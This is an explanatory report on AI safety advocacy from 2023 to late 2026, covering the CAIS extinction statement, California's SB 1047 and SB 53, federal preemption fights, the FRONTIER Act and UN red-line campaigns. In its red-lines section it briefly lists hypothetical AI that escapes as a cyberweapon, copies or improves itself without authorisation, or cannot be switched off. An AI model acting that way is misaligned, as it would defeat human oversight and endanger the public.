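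The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) makes a stronger claim in *AISN #28* (2023), a review of its year, saying that the statement "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK". Its evidence for the US is an answer from the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. When reporters raised the statement, she said the country must mitigate AI's risks in order to seize its opportunities, an answer that would fit almost any question about AI. CAIS's June newsletter also pointed to a new federal research strategy that mentioned existential risk from AI, and contrasted it with Jean-Pierre having laughed at the idea a few months before. But the newsletter came out a week after the statement, and officials take much longer than that to write a national strategy.

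CAIS says in the same annual review that it was one of the main technical advisers working with the UK's AI taskforce on the science track of the Bletchley summit. If that is right, its staff could influence the content of the summit more directly than any open letter could. The statement may have helped CAIS get the role, but CAIS does not say so.

CAIS's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the more modest hope of bringing the risk further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without seeming absurd. There is good evidence that this happened. Two heads of government institutions repeated the sentence in prepared speeches within five months. The scholarly article *Big bang, low bar* remarked that the subject had reached "some surprising tables" in government.

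### Did the companies sign to protect themselves?

Many readers immediately suspected the executives' motives. According to a comment under CAIS's announcement, the most common objection on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, was that the companies were attempting regulatory capture, meaning that they wanted governments to write rules that would keep competitors out.

Suppose a government requires a licence for every large AI model, and the tests, lawyers and paperwork for each licence cost $20 million. A company that has raised billions can easily pay this, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank cannot pay it and stay in business. The public may get safer models, but the large company also gets fewer rivals. Roose reported that Altman had expressed support for licensing the makers of the largest models, the policy these critics feared.

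Defenders of the statement replied that most of the signers were academics, who have no product to protect. This is a fair defence of the list as a whole, but a weaker one of the executives, who were the reason the statement made news. Academics are also less dominant at the top of the list. Of the first 50 people listed on CAIS's page, 20 work at companies that build AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI. CAIS also had some ties to the industry. According to its annual review, its researchers were helping OpenAI and Meta test their models for weaknesses, and it was advising xAI.

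Meta's absence could support either side. If large companies generally stood to gain from frightening legislators, Meta should have signed too. But Meta let outside developers use its models' weights, which a licensing system might have stopped.

The companies' later conduct reveals more about their motives than their signatures do. In 2024 OpenAI and Google opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that put safety duties on the developers of the most expensive models. Anthropic sought to narrow the bill, then cautiously supported the amended version. This is evidence that the signers did not welcome every kind of regulation. It does not rule out that they sought regulatory capture, because a company that wants rules as a barrier to competitors will still oppose rules whose costs fall mainly on itself. SB 1047 was such a rule, because few start-ups could afford to train a model large enough to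 be covered.

The opposition to SB 1047 better fits a simpler complaint, that the statement let executives look responsible without giving anything up. Müller and Spielkamp argue along these lines in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated decisions. They point out that the risk of extinction does not threaten any company's present business. Either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter. Their argument is sound about the risk but not about every remedy, since a ban on large training runs would cost these companies enormous sums. Talk of extinction is convenient for a company only while nobody ties it to a measure like that, and CAIS had not done so.

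### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The other main criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the risks AI already poses. In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" for this reason. Critics of the pause letter had said much the same that spring. Müller and Spielkamp have since made the argument more carefully, directing it at longtermism.

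Longtermists multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, which gives an expected loss greater than any harm that affects only the present. Someone who accepts this calculation will always put extinction first and treat discrimination or the exploitation of workers as minor. Yet researchers get figures like the 1 percent by asking experts for their opinion of an event that has never happened, and the arithmetic makes the opinion look like data. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that near-term and long-term work could in theory support each other, but not while one side's method is built to override the other's. They also suggest that violations of rights could weaken democracies until states can no longer cooperate against any great danger. They think longtermists neglect this path because it is harder to model, though they admit that the claim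 needs more research.

CAIS's sentence does not depend on longtermism, though this criticism has some force against longtermism itself. A 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today, so a reader who cares only about the living could sign for that reason. The objection that nobody can measure the 1 percent still applies, and it matters more than the one about future generations.

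Müller and Spielkamp also cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had directed to AI safety. This shows that the field had a rich supporter, but it would show distraction only if the foundation would otherwise have spent the money on the harms that AlgorithmWatch investigates. They offer no evidence of that.

CAIS considered the two causes compatible. Hendrycks said at the time that societies can manage several risks at once. In its June newsletter, CAIS supported proposals by the AI Now Institute to make developers legally liable for harm and to let humans override automated decisions.

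### The experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through the online platform Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment they assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about the benefits of AI, and the fourth read none.

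The participants then rated statements about whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The P value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

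| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
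| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the effects on those harms should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is significant. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, is the largest effect in the table and only just missed significance. It did not reappear in the third study. The third study's 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as the second study's. The procedures also differed, since each participant in the second study rated one randomly chosen immediate harm, whereas those in the third rated all of them.

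Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, reach a compatible conclusion from tests of campaign messages. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no link to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. The general public therefore seems more likely to pay attention to immediate harms than to extinction.

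Some readers have overstated the Zurich result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. She is unlikely to have tilted the result towards the campaigners, since she called their concern "sci-fi doom" when she publicised the paper.

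The experiments measured what people said after reading a handful of headlines once. They cannot show what months of such coverage would do, and by 2024 most participants, including those who read no headlines, had probably already met the idea of AI extinction. More importantly, Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators or foundations, the groups the critics were mostly worried about. People answering a survey can worry about every risk at once, but a legislator has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget, so each hour or dollar they give to one risk is unavailable for another.

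The evidence on legislators and funders is thin. Sayash Kapoor, in Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, described a "drastic shift" in the debate over a couple of years, from evidence-based safety to speculation about existential risk. He follows AI policy closely, but he was one of the pause letter's leading critics and was giving an impression rather than a count. The Bletchley summit is a more concrete case, because the British government chose to concentrate on frontier models and ministers spent most of the two days on them. But this was a distraction only if the same ministers would otherwise have met to discuss bias or working conditions. A proper test would compare hearings, bills and grants on present harms before and after May 2023, and separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT, which had put both kinds of risk in the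 news.

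## Lobbying for state laws and against federal preemption

The 2023 extinction statement proposed no policy, but within a year the lobbying arm of its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, was backing a detailed bill. On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive AI models. His office named its sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill or helps draft it, then organises support.

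Sponsors could back the bill without sharing a fear of human extinction. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, presented it as a way to hold "Big Tech accountable" for its unchecked power. Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund told KQED that people did not have to find stories of a murderous AI plausible to support it.

### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* required developers, before training a model, to write a safety and security protocol and build the means to shut the model down promptly. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, also lists annual audits and a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster for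 researchers.

The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The shutdown duty covered only models the developer directly controlled, so a company that published its model's weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies.

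SB 1047 would have covered few models. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would initially have applied only to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Meta's Llama 3.1, released while the bill was pending, would not have been covered, since Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, would have been covered. The research group Epoch AI put its training computation at more than 4 × 10^26 operations.

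Because the bill covered only models above both its computing and cost limits, falling chip prices would have exempted some developers even as their models grew. A leading AI chip of 2024 performed roughly 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations per hour in a large training run, so 10^26 operations took about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the training would have cost about $140 million, and the bill would have applied. At $1.40 an hour, it would have cost about $98 million, and the same model would have been exempt.

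Under SB 1047, a company that modified someone else's covered model took on duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in his *Guide to SB 1047* that it applied to almost no other developers.

### Letters for and against

Start-ups were nevertheless among the bill's loudest opponents. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 100 founders in June 2024, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told KQED that start-ups would end up hiring lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". Few start-ups would have come near the thresholds, so his claim was mostly wrong about the bill's direct duties. They had better reason to worry about losing access to the models that Meta and others give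 away, which many start-ups build on. A company might stop giving its model away if it feared liability for what others did with it.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar argument on behalf of academic research, which also depends on open models. In August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They thought methods for testing models were too immature to write into law. OpenAI told Wiener in a letter that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should regulate such risks instead.

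Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig published an open letter supporting SB 1047, which they called "remarkably light-touch" relative to the risks. In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign it. More than 120 actors, directors and other entertainment figures, including Mark Ruffalo and Jane Fonda, then did the same.

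The employees' letter is the most informative of these because some of its signers were contradicting their own employers about systems they had helped build. The founders' and investors' opposition was predictable because they had money at stake, but that does not make them wrong. The actors brought publicity and had no special knowledge of AI safety, though many had fought film studios over AI the year before.

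Both sides also used polls. Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reports that a sponsor's poll found 77 percent of Californians wanted companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent support for SB 1047 after telling respondents that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. Neither poll is strong evidence of what voters thought of the bill itself, which most had presumably never read.

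In July, Anthropic declined to support the bill without major amendments. It objected mainly to letting the state punish developers for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this in August. He dropped a proposed new regulatory agency, limited lawsuits filed before any harm, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but added "we are not certain of this". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Elon Musk as another cautious supporter, and Meta, Google and OpenAI among the opponents.

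These concessions won hesitant support from only one developer, and they removed most of the bill's power to prevent a disaster, as opposed to punishing a company after one.

### The Gray Swan dispute

In July 2024 critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing the security of AI models. SB 1047, which Hendrycks's organisation had sponsored, required outside audits, so Gray Swan might have gained customers from it.

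Hendrycks gave up his shares and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. He told the news site TechCrunch that he wanted to send a clear signal, and challenged the venture capitalists opposing the bill to show that their own motives were equally pure.

The conflict of interest was real, although nobody showed that it had influenced the bill. Hendrycks had been warning about AI risk for years before Gray Swan existed, and annual audits are common in safety law. His challenge to the investors was fair, since they stood to gain or lose far more, but that does not excuse his own conflict. A person asking a legislature to require a service should not own part of a company that could sell it. He would have been in a stronger position if he had sold his shares before his critics raised it.

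### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom gave two main reasons. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. In a passage quoted by The Hill, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill would give the public a false sense of security. Second, according to Axios, he objected that the bill set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting.

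Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two reasons are compatible if Newsom wanted to regulate dangerous uses rather than large models. But that approach misses cases where a developer loses control of a model, or has it stolen, before anyone has used it. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also noted that the bill's safeguards mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

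A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models but omits the vetoed bill's liability provisions, audits and shutdown duty. This suggests that he objected more to those burdens than to the size threshold, though a year of further AI progress and an expert report may also have changed his mind.

### What the next bills kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, including Li, to recommend rules for frontier models. Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The bill's sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The state Senate passed an early version 37–0 in May 2025, and Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. Meanwhile, Encode was dealing with a subpoena from OpenAI.

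New York's legislature had passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the legislature's leaders agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

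| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations; main duties only with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
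| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | New protections | New protections | No new protections |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

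The change to the safety plan requirement matters most. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Suppose a company publishes a plan to wait until after release to test whether its model can help build biological weapons, and somebody uses the model to build one. The attorney general could have argued under SB 1047 that the plan itself was careless, but under SB 53 the company has probably complied with the law if it followed its plan. The maximum fine also fell from $10 million to $1 million late in the process, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

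Under the weaker laws, outsiders can still compare companies' published plans and criticise the poor ones, and a government that receives incident reports can learn where stricter rules are necessary. The safety groups accepted a law that forces companies to disclose their precautions because they could not get one that included a test of whether those precautions were good enough.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the bill's passage shortly before the appearance of a federal draft in June. The federal draft's drafters later grouped SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related frontier-safety laws.

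A Republican version failed in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who had worked for Google, proposed a bill requiring safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, plus child-protection plans for popular chatbots. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then told the state Senate's majority leader in writing that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died. That June, Fiefia defeated a sitting senator from his own party in a primary, by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. He plans to bring the bill back.

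### The moratorium and its defeat

By then, the larger threat to such laws was federal preemption, in which a federal law or order displaces state laws on the same subject. Technology companies want preemption because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

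The complaint about conflicting rules has some merit. Matt Schruers, the association's president, cites laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. But the complaint is a poor argument against frontier AI laws, because only a handful of states have them, they resemble one another, and their main duties fall on companies that can easily afford to comply.

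In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with almost no federal rules to replace them. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected in a joint letter. More than 100 organisations, including civil rights and technology workers' groups, sent another. About 260 state legislators sent a letter opposing the measure in June, and 17 Republican governors did the same at the end of that month.

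The opposition was much broader than the AI safety movement. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group founded in 2024, campaigned alongside the child-safety group Common Sense Media and parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. The Teamsters, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, feared for jobs and for performers' control of their likenesses. Social conservatives such as the Institute for Family Studies wanted states to be able to protect children, and many Republicans objected on principle to the federal government overriding states. These groups signed different letters and would have disagreed about how states should regulate AI, but they agreed that states should keep the power to do so.

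Senate supporters of the moratorium tied it to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, represented Tennessee, where the music industry had won a state law against AI imitations of artists. She briefly agreed to a five-year moratorium with exemptions, but abandoned the deal after child-safety groups and others said the exemptions were too weak. She then proposed removing the moratorium entirely, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

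The margin makes the victory look larger than it was. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, also voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. Many of the 99 votes are weak evidence of what those senators thought of state AI laws, and even weaker evidence of their views on catastrophic risk.

### Preemption without Congress

President Trump continued to push for federal preemption after the vote. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed soon afterwards. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband funds to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

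Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has consistently argued that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement claiming that federal regulation already displaces conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Butler's group replied that the commission has no authority to displace them.

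The administration can still weaken state laws without winning in court. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a weaker law before any judge had ruled. Business groups had been asking for changes since 2024, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. In Utah, a bill died after the administration sent a letter. Safety groups can win a vote in Congress and still lose state laws this way, because each state decides for itself whether fighting the federal government is worthwhile.

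### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, the first draft to combine preemption with serious federal duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed outside verifier to check that the framework was adequate and that they followed it. The adequacy check would restore the judgement about quality that SB 53 lacks. In exchange, for three years states could not pass or enforce laws specifically targeting the development of AI models.

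Several groups again opposed preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" and ran advertisements aimed at Trahan. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote against the freeze, warning that companies would use it in court to strike down other state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reported opposition from within industry and organised labour.

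In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal scholar Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall as written. He objected partly because of timing, since a ban on state laws can take effect at once, while a federal duty protects nobody until an agency has written the rules and licensed the verifiers.

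Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a narrower preemption clause. States could not impose new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. But the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all laws the safety groups had worked for, as the clause's targets.

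The July bill also limited ongoing assessments of whether a safety framework was adequate to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Under the June draft, a verifier would also have judged the framework of a developer with $600 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI development over three years. Under the July bill, that developer would instead publish a framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. A research company that had spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would escape the main duties under both versions, however capable its models were.

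For those largest developers, the standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is far weaker than the 2023 pause letter's demand that systems be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The bill comes close to the letter's other demand, a pause, by letting the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a particular model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would be provisional for the first 45 days and could then be extended for 90 days at a time, with new findings required for each renewal. This power is narrower than the general, precautionary halt campaigners had asked for, because it applies to one developer at a time and only after the government has found an imminent danger.

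The audits raise the same conflict of interest as Gray Swan, but on a larger scale, because the bill would create a lucrative market for verifiers, whom the developers would choose and pay. To limit the conflict, the bill would require verifiers to be licensed and Congress to receive an annual report on their independence from the industry.

Several critics of the June draft welcomed the new version. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, called it "very much a step in the right direction", though he still saw important problems. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes auditing, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. These comments show that the bill had gained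 support from AI safety specialists, but Trahan's office chose them, so they do not show how opinion was divided overall.

### Where federal law stands

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the FRONTIER Act. One of them, Scott Peters of California, had signed the congressional letter against SB 1047 two years earlier. The House referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and it had not come to a vote by the start of December 2026.

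Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, in which AI companies and safety advocates had both financed super PACs. On 19 November Trahan announced a rewrite that would make federal law a minimum, which lawyers call floor preemption. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report a safety incident, as the June draft did, New York's stricter 72-hour deadline would survive, whereas the July text would have displaced it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rewrite would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

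A federal minimum standard would give the safety groups most of what they want, but industry would have much less reason to support the bill because companies would still face stricter rules in some states. Any bill also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and unpassed bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers expected some federal action, while Butler and Fiefia doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. As of early December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, and Congress had not preempted the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

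### How much the safety groups can claim

The groups have the strongest claim to credit in California, where they sponsored both bills. Sponsors help write the text, so SB 53 would probably not exist in its present form without them. Newsom and the developers did much to weaken it. Legislation in New York and Illinois is harder to credit to any one organisation, because each legislature could copy from the states before it.

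AI safety nonprofits deserve a smaller share of the credit for defeating the moratorium. Governors and attorneys general had their own powers to defend, and Republican senators had more reason to listen to 17 Republican governors than to an AI safety nonprofit. Blackburn changed her mind because of concerns about children and musicians rather than catastrophic risk. Encode and its allies did help connect groups that rarely work together, which probably made the opposition look less partisan.

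The 2026 revisions fall somewhere between these cases. Trahan's office says it narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of feedback, and the changes match what Encode, Bullock and others had requested. But state lawmakers and unions had asked for much the same, and Trahan had her own reasons to avoid a fight with them. The safety groups' influence is easier to see in the bill's technical parts, such as the definition of a loss of control and the duty to report dangers from models used only inside a company, because few others in the coalition had asked for those.

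## The call for red lines at the United Nations and the draft treaties

American laws reach only the developers that American authorities can fine or inspect, so several AI safety groups also want countries to agree to binding treaties. On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a United Nations (UN) meeting in New York. CeSIA and The Future Society organised it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. They urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

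More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signers included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The count is now more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations, according to the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The totals are small because the organisers invite only signers "of significant standing or achievement" and review each submission.

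The signatories have more diplomatic experience than those of the 2023 letters. Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos are former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the international body that inspects chemical weapons stockpiles. But the presidents and prime ministers who signed had all left office, so none could commit a government to anything. Some senior people at AI companies also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, but no leading American developer signed as a company.

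### Why the organisers left the lines open

The organisers offer ten examples of red lines. Six concern what people do with AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch, using it to kill without meaningful human control, or running mass surveillance. The other four concern what the systems can do, and would rule out AI that helps build weapons of mass destruction, that escapes into the world as an uncontrolled cyberweapon, that copies or greatly improves itself without human authorisation, or that nobody can switch off immediately.

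The campaign endorses none of the ten. Its organisers say scientists and diplomats will have to define the lines together. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked this when the campaign launched, pointing out that the details left to governments are "kinda the hard part".

The proposed red lines differ greatly in difficulty. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, so a ban on AI launch decisions would mostly formalise that commitment. A ban on superhuman persuasion would need a test of whether a system persuades people better than human experts do, and a rule about how many people it may be used on. A ban on unauthorised self-improvement would affect work companies are already doing.

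Leaving the choice of red lines open made the call easier to sign, but it also lets a government welcome the call without accepting any particular red line.

A year later the organisers proposed a specific red line. On 24 September 2026 CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which runs diplomatic events on AI, asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, until it can be done safely. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) also calls for an independent authority with enforcement powers, auditors who set the scope of their own tests, and immediate negotiations. The reason given is that companies currently set their own limits, measure themselves against them and judge the result. Four days after publication, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. It is too soon for a fair comparison with the first call, but one would expect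 a text with a specific demand to gather signatures more slowly at first.

### What governments did before the deadline

The organisers' headline demand is a working agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026. Their suggested steps set an easier target for the end of that year: either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states launching them. By late November 2026, governments had produced neither.

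On 21 September 2026, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders backed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. They wanted mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with adequate access, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Later that week, AI Safety Connect put the number of heads of state and government backing the call at more than 27.

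This goes much further than the silence of a year earlier, and a threshold that triggers a meeting of states resembles a red line. But the leaders did not prohibit anything, set a threshold or open negotiations. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch.

France then held its own meeting, and on 9 November six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Under the commitments, developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and set up ways to interrupt them, while governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm (ABC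 Color, 2026, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*).

The promise to build shutdown mechanisms resembles one of the campaign's ten examples. CeSIA nevertheless said the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk that would oblige anyone to use those mechanisms. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

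States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons, one of the proposed red lines, for years, and the Future of Life Institute opposed such weapons in a 2015 letter. On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that most countries supported work towards a treaty, and that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark complained that states had settled for talk "for the 14th year". If states have got no further on the most familiar of the proposed red lines, 15 months was never a realistic schedule for the newer ones.

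Senior UN officials have been more receptive than the large powers. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines on 7 September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked states for a global framework on AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). He told the Security Council the same day that the framework should rest on common baselines for frontier systems and "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His timetable runs most of a year past the campaign's deadline, and he leaves office at the end of December.

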